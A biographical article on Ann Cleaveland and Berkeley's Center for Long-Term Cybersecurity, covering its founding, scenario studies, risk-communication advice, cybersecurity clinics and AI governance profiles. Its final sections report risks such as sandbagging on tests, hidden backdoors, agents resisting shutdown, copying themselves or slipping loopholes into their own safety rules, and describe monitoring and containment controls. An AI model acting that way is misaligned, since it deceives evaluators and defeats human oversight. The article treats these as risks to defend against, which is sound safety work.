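# Ann Cleaveland: Career and Leadership of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

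## Education, climate philanthropy and the move to Berkeley

Ann Cleaveland is the Executive Director of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research center in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. The center studies future security problems that digital technology may bring, and it tries to broaden the range of people who work on them. Its programs include the AI Security Initiative, which covers the security and governance of artificial intelligence, and a cybersecurity clinic, where trained students give free help to organizations that cannot afford to pay for it. Cleaveland co-founded the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, a network of such university programs, in 2021 and now chairs it, according to *Ann Cleaveland*, a short biography from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program. Before Berkeley, she worked in climate philanthropy.

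### A center for possible futures

The center was made possible by one donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation of Menlo Park, California, and the size of the gift was partly due to tax law. In March 2014 the foundation's board approved a "Cyber Initiative" of $20 million over five years. Larry Kramer, then the foundation's president, wrote in a post later that year that government and industry were already spending heavily to keep out hackers and thieves, but hardly anyone was considering the lasting consequences of the defenses they chose. He added that few institutions treated internet policy as central to their work, few people had the right training, and there was almost no money to support them.

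That summer the foundation discovered that it had to pay out more than it had budgeted for 2014 to keep the excise tax on its earnings at one percent. By September the extra sum was as much as $50 million, all of which had to be paid out before December 31. The board put $5 million toward the Ebola outbreak in Africa. For the rest, it agreed to invite proposals from Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. Kramer argued that universities could support analysts who were independent of both government and industry, and that these three already had strong faculty across their campuses who lacked the money and impetus to work together. Kramer also admitted to the more practical reason that few institutions can absorb $15 million at short notice and use it well.

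Each school received $15 million, three quarters of the original five-year budget for the whole initiative. The new grants brought the Hewlett Foundation's commitment to $65 million, which it described as the largest to the field by any private donor up to then.

MIT would work on measurement and on models of how large digital systems behave, Stanford would work on trust and the governance of networks, and Berkeley would assess the range of paths that cybersecurity might take. *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (Schaffhauser, 2014) quoted Steven Weber, a professor at the School of Information who later served as the Berkeley center's faculty director. Weber said the center would first map out what the security problem would "come to mean a few years hence", and only then organize research on it across disciplines.

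That order of work is unusual, since security research more often starts from a known threat. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *For The Establishment Of The Center For Long-Term Cybersecurity*, has the same emphasis. It describes research on possible security scenarios and how their technical, political and economic aspects intersect, involving academics from information, law, computer science, public policy and engineering. Scenario planning suits this remit because it involves writing several different, plausible accounts of the future and testing present decisions against each of them, without predicting which will happen. Scenario work was therefore part of the center's purpose from the start, some years before Cleaveland arrived.

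Accounts of the founding date differ by a few weeks or months. The Hewlett Foundation recorded the award on November 20, 2014, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* dates the center's establishment to a Hewlett gift that month. The university's job postings and the center's *2022 Annual Report* give 2015. The center probably received the money in late 2014 and began work in 2015.

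UC Berkeley's *Deputy Director (0378U)*, a job posting from spring 2026, describes the center's approach as having two pillars: a focus on the future of digital security, and an effort to expand who participates in the field. The first was clearly part of Hewlett's remit, but the second goes further. The foundation had hoped to add "diversity to the cybersecurity conversation", chiefly by mixing academic disciplines and bringing in outside parties, whereas the center now also wants to reach small charities and local governments.

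### Rice, Presidio and ClimateWorks

Cleaveland holds a bachelor's degree from Rice University in Houston and an MBA in sustainable management from the Presidio Graduate School in San Francisco. Aspen Digital and MIT's *Ann Cleaveland* both list these degrees, but without years or the subject of the bachelor's degree. A third biography, *Ann Cleaveland* on the law and national security website Lawfare, cites more than fifteen years of experience in philanthropy, non-profit management and industry. The three biographies name only one employer before Berkeley, the ClimateWorks Foundation, where Cleaveland was Senior Director of Strategic Planning. They name no company for the industry experience.

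ClimateWorks makes grants to organizations working to cut greenhouse gas emissions and helps other foundations decide how to spend their climate money. It began in 2008 intending to play a much more commanding role. As *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) recounts, the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations pledged more than $1 billion over five years, which roughly doubled annual philanthropic spending on the problem. The consulting firm McKinsey received nearly $45 million, mainly to develop a strategy. The planners drew a grid of six world regions by five economic sectors and estimated how much emissions could fall in each square. New donors were supposed to align their giving with this plan, which became known as the "Sudoku".

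ClimateWorks invested heavily in the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, which ended without an agreement, and in a US cap-and-trade bill that never came to a vote in the Senate. Hewlett and Packard then commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks's early years. Gayle Peterson, who wrote the study, called the organization "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". She found that it lacked a clear structure, collaborated too little and had failed to attract other funders, and that its grid left out shifts in public attitudes.

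The reorganization started in 2012, when Charlotte Pera became president and chief executive. That November, about 20 people from the three founding funders met at Hewlett to discuss what to do next. The meeting led to the Funders Table, an informal collaboration of large climate funders that by 2020 drew members from roughly 20 institutions in the United States and Europe. ClimateWorks kept making grants but also became more of a service organization for other foundations. It built a database of who was funding what and where, ran meetings and learning groups, and took on cross-border work that nobody else was doing. Pera said the point was to let funders learn and plan together, without trying to make them all share exactly the same vision.

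Cleaveland's part in this is known only in outline. According to Lawfare, she led several initiatives that supported "a large, philanthropic collaborative" in responding to climate change in a more strategic, effective and science-based way. Lawfare doesn't name the collaborative or give the years. The description fits the Funders Table, and it fits ClimateWorks after 2012 much better than the earlier ClimateWorks with its grid, though that is an inference. If it is right, her job was to assemble evidence and set out choices for a loose group of foundations, each of which decided for itself how to spend its money.

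It is hard to judge how well this worked. ClimateWorks estimated that foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion to climate work in 2019, double the 2015 total. Growing alarm about the climate could account for much of that rise, and it would be hard to justify crediting a share of it to one planner. The reorganized ClimateWorks also had critics. Edouard Morena, a lecturer at the University of London Institute in Paris who has written a book on climate philanthropy, described "a very closed kind of network of funders" in which groups outside the shared strategy struggled to get grants. Kramer, who had joined the ClimateWorks board in 2013, conceded that the continuing impression of an insiders' club was hurting its efforts.

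### The succession from Betsy Cooper

The center's founding executive director, Betsy Cooper, had a background much closer to the subject. Cooper is a lawyer with a doctorate in politics from Oxford. According to Lawfare's *Betsy Cooper*, she had been an attorney advisor and a policy counselor at the US Department of Homeland Security and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford's center for international security. She left Berkeley to start the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, a San Francisco program that trains people from the technology industry to work on public policy.

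Cooper had left by November 8, 2018, when the Aspen Institute's *craigslist founder’s gift will fund policy incubator and explanatory journalism project* (2018) introduced her as the leader of the new hub and referred to her Berkeley job in the past tense. It is less clear when Cleaveland took over. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019), a press release of February 7, 2019, quotes Weber as Faculty Director and mentions no executive director. The center's review of 2020 links to a joint interview with Cleaveland and Weber and lists a *Harvard Business Review* article that the two wrote with Jessica Newman and Grace Gordon. That review gives Cleaveland no title, but the 2022 annual report calls her Executive Director. These sources place her at the center by the end of 2020, but she could have taken the post at any time after Cooper left, possibly before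 the Aspen announcement.

The handover came around the time Hewlett's founding grant ended in November 2019. The grant had averaged $3 million a year for 60 months. Hewlett made a further grant for the center's ongoing work, but in its review of 2020 the center also thanked Booz Allen Hamilton, the Charles Koch Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Facebook, Microsoft and several others, which suggests that it could no longer rely, or no longer wished to rely, on one foundation's money. Having spent years among grantmakers, Cleaveland would have known how they choose what to fund.

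Cleaveland moved between two organizations that Hewlett funded. The foundation co-founded ClimateWorks and remained one of its main funders, and Kramer was already on the ClimateWorks board when Hewlett made the Berkeley grant. This overlap shows how few large donors funded two quite different fields, but it is not evidence of why the university hired Cleaveland.

She has held one other post at Berkeley, as Interim Executive Director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science, a campus hub for research methods in computing and statistics. The biographies give no dates for this post. Lawfare mentions ClimateWorks but not the institute, so she may well have held the interim job during her years at the center.

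### The executive director and the faculty

Like many university research centers, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has both a faculty director and an executive director. The faculty director is a professor who lends the center academic authority and helps guide its scholarship, usually for a limited term. Cleaveland, the executive director, is a manager. Lawfare describes her as responsible for building partnerships, running day-to-day operations and "stewarding a strategy" that serves the center's mission. A 2024 UC Berkeley job posting describes a similar arrangement at the university's data science institute, where the executive director develops the institute's vision and agenda "under the direction of" its faculty director, oversees program administration and raises outside money.

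The center distinguished most clearly between managing research and directing it in 2024, when it advertised for a third kind of leader, a Research Director. UC Berkeley's *Associate/Full Researcher* (2024) sought a full-time scholar with a doctorate who would set the center's "intellectual agenda and future direction", supervise the academic staff of its existing programs, including the one on AI and security, and act as principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a funded project. Under that plan, Cleaveland, as Executive Director, would have been the Research Director's partner and handled daily operations with a small administrative staff.

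Two years later the university described the executive role more broadly. In 2026 it sought a Deputy Director to support the Executive Director in "strategic, intellectual and operational leadership" of the programs in cyber and AI security. The executive role now included intellectual leadership. The job may have grown, or the earlier posting may simply have been written to appeal to scholars. The deputy's duties also suggest what reaches the executive office, including program budgets, multi-million-dollar grant proposals, and program planning with affiliated faculty. Cleaveland's stated research interests have broadened as well. Lawfare lists the governance of cyber risk, while Tech Policy Press' *Ann Cleaveland* lists the governance of "cyber and AI risk". MIT adds secure clean energy, which reflects her earlier climate work.

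Cleaveland has also stayed while the center's faculty directors changed. Weber was Faculty Director in 2019. Andrew Reddie became a co-director in 2022 and served alongside Chris Hoofnagle. Both ended their terms in 2023, and the center then announced Marti Hearst, the School of Information's interim dean, as the next Faculty Director. An executive who stays through such changes maintains relationships with funders and partners from one faculty director to the next, which can give her more influence over a center's direction than her formal role does.

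Cleaveland's duties, as Lawfare lists them, cover new partnerships and large gifts, so she can fairly take some of the credit for these, though faculty and program directors also raise money. Credit for a technical report belongs first to the people who wrote it. Biographical notes tend to blur this distinction. Aspen Digital reports that "under Ann's leadership" the center won Berkeley's 2022 Chancellor's Award for Research in the Public Interest, which recognized the whole institution for its research. American University's 2024 Inclusive Technology Policy Changemaker Award, which MIT lists, went to Cleaveland herself.

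## Leading the center: scenarios, risk communication and cybersecurity clinics

### Scenarios for 2025 and 2030

In 2018, around the time Cleaveland arrived, the center was already working with CNA, a non-profit research organization that advises US government agencies, on four scenarios for digital security in 2025. In one, governments tried and failed to keep quantum computers from criminal networks. In another, companies handed their security to an AI system that found intrusions and patched flaws in real time, but also watched everything users did. In the third, the internet was split between countries that let large technology firms run it and countries that treated it as an instrument of the state. In the last, data about people became so exact that they took on several digital identities to regain some freedom.

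None of the four scenarios included a pandemic. In August 2020 the center published a second set, also for 2025, about how digital security might change after COVID-19. Clifford Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information, recommended them to its mailing list as thought-provoking and "not highly technical" (Lynch, 2020, *Scenarios for the Post-Pandemic Future of Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley CLCT*). Cleaveland and Weber gave an interview that year on the value of taking the long view, so she was publicly advocating the method by then. But the center's review of 2020 credits no individual authors for the scenarios.

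In 2025, Weber and Nick Merrill, who directs a research lab at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, reviewed the 2018 scenarios. They thought the scenario writers had correctly predicted that AI and quantum computing would advance in jumps and that governments would come to treat chips and AI as national assets. The writers had underestimated how far fake video and audio would undermine trust in evidence. Merrill and Weber were most bothered by the treatment of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and called it "an ironic and unacceptable miss". Criminal groups had started renting out their tools to other criminals, but the writers focused on the technology and paid too little attention to this business model.

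The review is frank, though the center was assessing its own work. Counting hits and misses is also an odd way to judge scenarios, which aren't meant as predictions. A better test, which Merrill and Weber don't consider, would be whether a company or ministry made a different decision in 2018 because it had read the scenarios.

Cleaveland's role is much clearer in the next round, Cybersecurity Futures 2030, which the World Economic Forum and CNA supported. She was one of five lead authors of the main report, the Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023). The others came from the center, CNA and the law firm Steptoe & Johnson. The report credits Andrew Reddie, then the center's faculty co-director, and Ruby Booth with leading scenario development.

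Between January and April 2023, the center wrote four fictional but plausible accounts of the world in about 2030, built around trade-offs that decision-makers would soon face. From May to September, it took them to workshops in Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and held online sessions with people from Britain and several other European countries. Each workshop mixed people from government, business, universities and civil society. The organizers ran all the workshops in much the same way, because they mainly wanted to compare the answers. If groups in Kigali and Singapore read the same story and worry about different things, the difference probably comes from the groups.

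Participants everywhere feared that new technology and new kinds of crime were outpacing people's ability to tell which products and information to trust, and nearly all of them now regarded false information online as a core security problem. The authors concluded that cybersecurity would become "less about protecting the confidentiality and availability of information" and more about its integrity and provenance, meaning whether anyone has altered it and where it came from.

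Participants agreed less about who should provide this trust. Those in Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates thought a stable government that kept to its long-term plans could become a trusted "brand", and so attract skilled workers and gain a say in international standards. African and EU participants put more weight on regulators who could hold multinational companies to account. The Americans disagreed among themselves about whether government or the private sector was in charge. Everyone thought the two had to work together, but many doubted that they would under current incentives.

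The authors also argued that how fast a country moves online will affect its security at least as much as any particular technology, since every new user is a new target. They saw an opportunity for developing countries to build security in from the start, which richer countries mostly had not done. Hardly anyone in the workshops still thought it possible or desirable to stop the flow of personal data completely, and the discussion had moved on to getting a fair return for the data. Rwandan participants worried that companies were developing AI models without African data. Another finding, related to Cleaveland's old field, was that electric vehicle chargers and smart power grids will connect many more devices to networks, and such devices have a poor security record.

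The report acknowledges that six sets of workshops can't support strong claims about whole regions, since one session in New Delhi does not represent India, nor does one in Kigali represent Africa. It also warns that people interpret scenarios according to what seems urgent at the time. Participants mentioned AI about ten times as often as other emerging technologies, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The introduction presents this figure as a likely case of recency bias, but the report later repeats it as part of a finding. The report also describes agreement in phrases like "nearly universal", without counts, so it is hard to know how many people held a given view. It is most useful as a record of how informed people in different places were thinking in 2023.

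In December 2023, Lynch wrote to the mailing list again and welcomed the project as longer-term thinking of a kind that is "a rarity in discussions of cybersecurity". Cleaveland presented the findings at Davos on January 17, 2024, in a half-hour World Economic Forum session, and moderated a discussion with Ken Xie, the founder and chief executive of the security company Fortinet. Fortinet was one of the project's four corporate funders, along with Meta, Okta and Repsol. The project's report described the companies' gifts as support for independent academic research, and nothing in the findings obviously favors Fortinet. Still, Cleaveland's only discussion partner on stage ran a company that had helped pay for the work and sells products against the threats it describes. The World Economic Forum's *Reflections on Davos 2024* (2024) later summarized the project's message as "trust, tempo and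 talent", which is easy to remember but omits the regional differences that the workshops were designed to find.

### Telling users about uncertain risks

In 2020 Cleaveland also worked on what companies should tell their users when they know that something may be wrong but don't yet know how bad it is. The center published a report on this for digital platforms, *Designing Risk Communications*. Cleaveland, Weber and Jessica Newman, who led the AI Security Initiative, then presented the findings that September in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "The Art of Communicating Risk". The center also credits Grace Gordon, then a master's student at Berkeley, as an author, though summaries from the time name only the other three.

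If companies warn users about every possible problem, users soon stop reading the warnings. Companies also do damage by waiting until they are sure. Fortuna (2020), in *The Art Of Communicating Cleantech Risk*, quotes the article's view that customers see such delays as incompetence or, worse, as "obfuscation and protection of corporate reputations at the expense ...".

Cleaveland and her co-authors thought that the people in charge of these messages underestimate their audience. Users would rather have certainty, but they can cope without it if they get some basic facts and a way to use them. The blogger sgsubra (2020), in *The Art of Communicating Risk*, lists what the authors wanted a notice to do:

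- concentrate on information that bears directly on a decision the user has to make;
- use numbers in place of adjectives such as "rare" or "common";
- cover the benefits as well as the risks;
- compare the risk with alternatives that people already know;
- make clear how good the information is so far.

In a hypothetical case, a platform finds a flaw in its location-sharing feature. A typical notice might say that the flaw affected "a small number of users". Under the template, the company would give users information they can act on. It would say that it believes the flaw exposed about two in every thousand accounts, that it has checked only half of its records, and that turning the feature off removes the risk but also stops friends from finding the user.

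The article also recommended that companies adopt a standard format for notices instead of improvising, so that users know what to expect the next time. It advised judging a notice by whether it equipped users to understand and manage the risk, and by whether trust grows over the longer term. It also recommended that companies plan for notices while still designing a product, and build in feedback to check whether users are making better-informed choices.

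This advice is sensible but demanding for companies. A company that publishes an early estimate will sometimes alarm people for nothing, while a competitor that keeps quiet faces no consequences unless someone finds out. The paper cites the long-term value of trust, which is a real but slow incentive. A standard format would help more if whole industries adopted it, because people would then notice when a company kept quiet.

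### Citizen Clinic and the Consortium

A cybersecurity clinic follows the model of law and medical schools, where students learn by serving real clients or patients under supervision. Its clients include charities, small towns, rural school districts and small utilities. A team of students works out what could go wrong for the client, helps it write security policies and prepare for an incident, and teaches its staff to recognize common attacks.

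Berkeley started Citizen Clinic, one of the first such programs, in 2018. It is a semester-long course at the School of Information. Several of its clients have had dangerous enemies. CAA Chicago's *Berkeley Cybersecurity Clinic Helps Nonprofits* describes how seven students worked with the Traverse Project, which tracks sex-trafficking networks. The students helped its volunteers stay anonymous to protect them and their families from traffickers who may have money and powerful friends. Another team wrote a security playbook for a law firm that defends human and environmental rights in developing countries.

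The clinic was small. In 2020 it had seven client organizations, with 17 students in the spring and six in the summer. By March 2024, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Citizen Clinic* (2024), it had trained 165 students and served 17 non-profits on four continents. That is roughly ten students per client, which suggests that the clinic gave close attention to a few organizations, but also shows why one university could never meet the need alone.

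Cleaveland probably inherited Citizen Clinic, since it began in the year Cooper left, and Sean Brooks was its director in 2020. Her own contribution to the later work is clearer. In 2020 the center put a security guide and teaching materials online for other universities. Cleaveland and partners at other institutions then set up the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics so that clinics could share what they had learned and help new ones start. Cybil Portal's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* dates the founding to May 2021. The Consortium had five founding clinics, according to the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026). Within a year, people in Peru and Taiwan were asking how to build something similar, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Clinics Create Online Defense for the Public Good*. Peru has since gained a clinic.

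In June 2023, Google pledged more than $20 million to create or expand 20 clinics in the United States by 2025. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the money alongside Kemba Walden, the acting National Cyber Director, and Cleaveland attended with clinic students from around the country. She told CBS News that half a million dollars from Google would double the number of students in Berkeley's Citizen Clinic. A year later, Google chose 15 more institutions to start clinics, which raised its commitment to over $25 million and 25 clinics, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics* (2024). Dakota State University, one of the 15, received $1 million.

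The Consortium wants a clinic in every US state by 2030. By July 2026 it had 60 clinics in eight countries, 44 of them in 29 states, according to Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026). It must therefore add 21 states in about four and a half years, or nearly five a year. It had clinics in 27 states and Washington, D.C., at the end of 2025, so the recent pace is a little too slow. The remaining states may well be harder to add, because they have had the same chances to apply for money and have not yet opened a clinic.

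The benefit to clients and students is harder to establish. Dakota State University reports that the clinics trained more than 3,700 students and served more than 900 organizations over five years. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports 2,238 students and 713 organizations for 2025 alone, with nearly half of the organizations in critical sectors such as local government, health care, utilities and schools. If both sets of figures are right, well over half of the Consortium's work in its first five years took place in 2025. That is possible, since many of the clinics Google paid for were new, but the two counts may also follow different rules.

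These figures measure activity. They don't show whether a water utility fixed the weaknesses students found, or whether it suffered fewer break-ins than a similar utility without a clinic. Comparing break-ins would be hard even with good records, because serious attacks on any one small organization are rare. Checking after a year which recommendations clients had followed would be much easier. Claremont Graduate University says clinic work has led to internships, jobs and professional certificates, but gives no numbers. The case for clinics currently depends on their reach, their low price for clients and the plausible idea that some expert help is better than none.

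The center has tried to connect clinics with other kinds of community cyber defense. In June 2023 it held the first Cyber Civil Defense Summit, a one-day conference on how charities, hospitals, local governments and small businesses can protect themselves online. More than 100 people came. The speakers included Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist and one of the center's donors. The center moved the second summit, in June 2024, to Washington to be closer to the officials it wanted to reach. Sarah Powazek directs the center's Public Interest Cybersecurity Program, which works in this area. The center also runs the Cyber Resilience Corps with the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva. The corps brings together clinics, volunteer groups and similar programs. Cleaveland wrote about volunteers in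 a June 2026 proposal.

### Other offices and awards

Cleaveland's main role outside the center is chair of the Consortium, although the two overlap a good deal. In 2023 the center described itself as the Consortium's co-chair, but later biographies, including MIT's, name Cleaveland as its chair. She also sits on the judging panel for the Cyber Policy Awards, according to an undated biography from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Bay Area policy organization. The MIT and Tech Policy Press biographies mention her interim post at the Berkeley Institute for Data Science but no corporate or charity board seats.

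Her appearances at Davos were speaking engagements and gave her no standing role at the World Economic Forum. Besides the session with Xie, she joined a 2024 panel there called "Cracking the Code" with Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare, and three others, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open Forum* (2024). American University gave her its award in 2024, a year after Google's pledge, when the clinics were getting national attention.

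## How AI security became part of the center's work

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had artificial intelligence on its agenda before it had a program for it. In 2017, while Betsy Cooper still ran the center, its researchers drafted their scenarios for 2025, and the center later listed the rise of AI first among the trends behind them.

The start date of the AI Security Initiative is less clear. In its 2023 annual report, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote that it had launched the program "five years ago". The report also mentions Cleaveland's talk at Davos in January 2024, so five years back could mean 2018 or early 2019. Cooper had left by November 2018, and Cleaveland had the job by May 21, 2020, when the podcast network Security Weekly (2020) introduced her as Executive Director. The initiative could therefore have begun under either of them or between their tenures,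 and this evidence does not establish that Cleaveland founded it.

The program first focused on problems close to ordinary cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes research on how weaknesses in AI systems could affect global security, for instance through automated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. The researchers soon moved toward the broader question of how to get organizations to keep their promises about AI.

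### From principles to procedures

Jessica Newman, then a research fellow, led the initiative in 2020. That year it published *Decision Points in AI Governance*, an analysis of 35 recent efforts to put AI principles into practice. Will Hunt, a graduate student, interviewed aviation experts to find out whether companies were in a "race to the bottom," cutting corners on safety to adopt AI before their competitors.

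The initiative also began a year of work with the California Department of Technology. According to the center, the researchers looked at AI tools in state agencies such as the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Department of Fish and Wildlife. They wanted to recommend statewide policies for buying, building and monitoring them, and planned a report for the summer of 2021. By early 2024 the center was doing similar work for Washington State, where it interviewed government employees about how they used generative AI and what guidance they wanted.

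In 2022 the initiative opened the AI Policy Hub, which trained Berkeley graduate students to do research that policymakers could use. CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, announced that its Policy Lab would run the Hub jointly with the initiative. Newman co-directed the Hub and directed the AI Security Initiative, according to *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI and other powerful technologies, supported the launch. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* counts 18 fellows in three cohorts, with 11 faculty advisors.

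The fellows' subjects went far beyond computer security. In the first cohort, Micah Carroll studied whether recommendation systems designed to keep users engaged over the long term have an incentive to manipulate them. Angela Jin looked for ways to help defense lawyers test the statistical software used to produce evidence in criminal cases. The second cohort's projects included preventing deception by language models. CITRIS credits the fellows with some influence on national policy but doesn't name a policy.

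The program's best-documented influence is on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress told NIST in 2020 to draft guidance on AI risk. As *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recounts, NIST spent 18 months on it, with extensive comments from government, industry and civil society, and published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions:

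- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risk, and under what policies.
- **Map:** work out what could go wrong in the setting where people will use the system.
- **Measure:** test, analyze and track those risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on first, and act.

Newman, Anthony Barrett and other Berkeley colleagues commented on the framework as NIST developed it. Barrett is a Washington-based visiting scholar with the initiative who specializes in standards for very severe risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*. An earlier paper from this group, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), had urged NIST to cover catastrophic risks. It took a cautious approach, offering small, simple pieces of guidance that NIST could adopt at once and that fitted the way companies already manage risk, and leaving the harder topics for later.

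Under the final framework, organizations should safely halt development and deployment if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. The Berkeley researchers had wanted a provision like this, but NIST received comments from many people, and it is hard to know whose mattered. The center later claimed that its research had "informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", but calling the framework regulation overstates its force, since it is voluntary.

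The evidence is firmer that NIST used Newman's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in early 2023. NIST's framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and the Taxonomy complements it with guidelines for teams that build AI systems. NIST chose the Taxonomy as one of a few outside resources for its online Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, which is meant to make the framework easier to use in product development. This was an endorsement, though it didn't make the Taxonomy part of the framework. The center also reports that several companies and government agencies, which it doesn't name, have used the Taxonomy in their AI governance.

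### A profile for general-purpose models

The NIST framework covers every kind of AI in every sector, so it can't go into much detail about any of them. A risk-management standards profile fills in that detail for one class of system. In 2023 a team led by Barrett published a profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models, like those behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The first update, version 1.1, followed in January 2025.

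That update, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), keeps NIST's four functions and numbered subcategories and adds guidance under them, so a company that already uses the framework can find the extra steps where it would expect them. The guidance is mainly for the few developers of the largest models. A firm building an app on top of such a model would need only some of it, generally not the expensive parts, and a maker of small, single-purpose systems would need none. The guidance also covers models that a company never releases, because its own staff could misuse them.

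Some of the risks they name come from scale. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw or bias can appear in all of them at once. They also want developers to consider whether a model could help people make weapons, manipulate or deceive users, damage trust in democratic processes, or behave in ways its developer no longer understands or controls.

A developer may worry that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first step is to establish who should deal with this risk. Barrett and colleagues assign each task to whoever has much better information or ability to act than others in the supply chain. Here that is the developer, since a company that only rents the model knows far less about it. Under Map, the developer lists help with weapons as a foreseeable misuse, judges how much harm it could cause, and sets a threshold for unacceptable risk.

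Under Measure, the developer brings in a red team, people who deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of the model. A reassuring result isn't conclusive, because a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, which is known as sandbagging. If no good test exists for a risk, the developer still has to record and track it.

Under Manage, the developer can increase the model's size in steps and test it after each one, pay for an independent audit, or release the model to a small group first. The developer reviews all these findings before each major decision to invest or release. If the risk is over the threshold, it stops until it can bring the risk down. It also publishes its findings, except for details that would help an attacker, which it can still give to auditors.

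This process gives the developer many chances to stop, but the developer also chooses the threshold. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which cites the first version of the profile as an application of the NIST framework, criticizes the framework because companies are free to ignore it and NIST never specifies how much risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues go further than NIST by making a threshold one of their minimum expectations, but they can't force anyone to set a strict one. They describe the profile as a form of "soft law" that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules, and they published a companion document that matches the profile's guidance to the European Union's AI Act.

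Models that anyone can download are a particularly difficult case because the developer cannot shut down systems that other people build with their copies. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers release a model in stages before making it downloadable, and they argue that smaller open models can provide many of the same benefits. Following this advice would still require open developers to give up some of what they value most, which the team acknowledges is one of the hardest trade-offs in the guidance.

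The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included the first version of the profile in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and the center reports endorsements from "numerous key stakeholders", again without naming them. It is harder to tell whether the profile has changed any large developer's behavior. Barrett and colleagues based part of their guidance on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already doing, so a company whose practice matches the profile may have been working that way before it was published. The team also tried out the guidance retrospectively on existing models. Such tests can show whether the steps are workable, but not whether a company would follow them if that meant delaying a valuable product.

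CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* called version 1.1 the first annual update. The update added material on sandbagging, models' awareness of their own situation, job losses, and hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove. The team left AI agents for future work.

### When the system acts by itself

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and plans and carries out the steps itself, often using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. In February 2026 the initiative published a separate 67-page profile for agents, written by Nada Madkour, Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan. They again followed NIST's four functions, but they thought guidance centered on a single model might no longer be enough, because much of the danger depends on what an agent can access and which other agents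 it works with.

A chatbot can give harmful advice to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but that person still has to carry out the work. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Madkour and the other authors warn that an agent could automate parts of several stages, including data collection, planning and simulated experiments. Evaluators therefore have to test whether the agent can complete a whole sequence of dangerous actions in realistic conditions. They must also look at combinations of abilities, since two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

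Developers should still remove weapons information from training data and teach the model to refuse. But they should also give an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires, and divide complex tasks so that one compromised agent can do only limited damage.

Mistakes can also spread between agents. If one agent invents a fact, others may act on it. A malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent, much like a computer worm between machines. An agent that is safe by itself may contribute to harm when it works with others, so testing agents one at a time can miss the problem.

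The longest part of the guidance deals with loss of control. An agent may act faster than people can follow, interfere with attempts to shut it down, or acquire resources and copy itself. In one example, a company asks an agent to help draft the agent's own safety rules, and the agent quietly favors rules with loopholes it can use later.

Madkour and the other authors advise companies to treat sufficiently capable agents as untrusted. They don't assume that agents have bad intentions. Their reason is that advanced models have shown resistance to shutdown and other subversive behavior. They want companies to do the following:

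- confine such an agent to a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world unobserved;
- check its plans before it carries them out;
- let software watch routine actions, send unusual or high-stakes ones to a human reviewer, and refer the most critical to a senior committee;
- shut the agent down automatically if it goes beyond its permissions, and find out why before restarting it.

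How much of this applies depends on the system's level of autonomy, from L0, where a person directly controls it, to L5, where the user only observes. Systems at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and strict permission management.

These controls have drawbacks, some of which the profile discusses. Complete logs can turn into surveillance of the people who use an agent, so the profile recommends recording only what is necessary, encrypting it and deleting it after a set time. Human review can also fail, because agents may work too fast for reviewers or know more than they do, and reviewers who approve requests all day get tired. Using "guardian" AI systems for some of the monitoring leaves less for people to check, but a guardian built on a model similar to the agent's could make the same mistakes.

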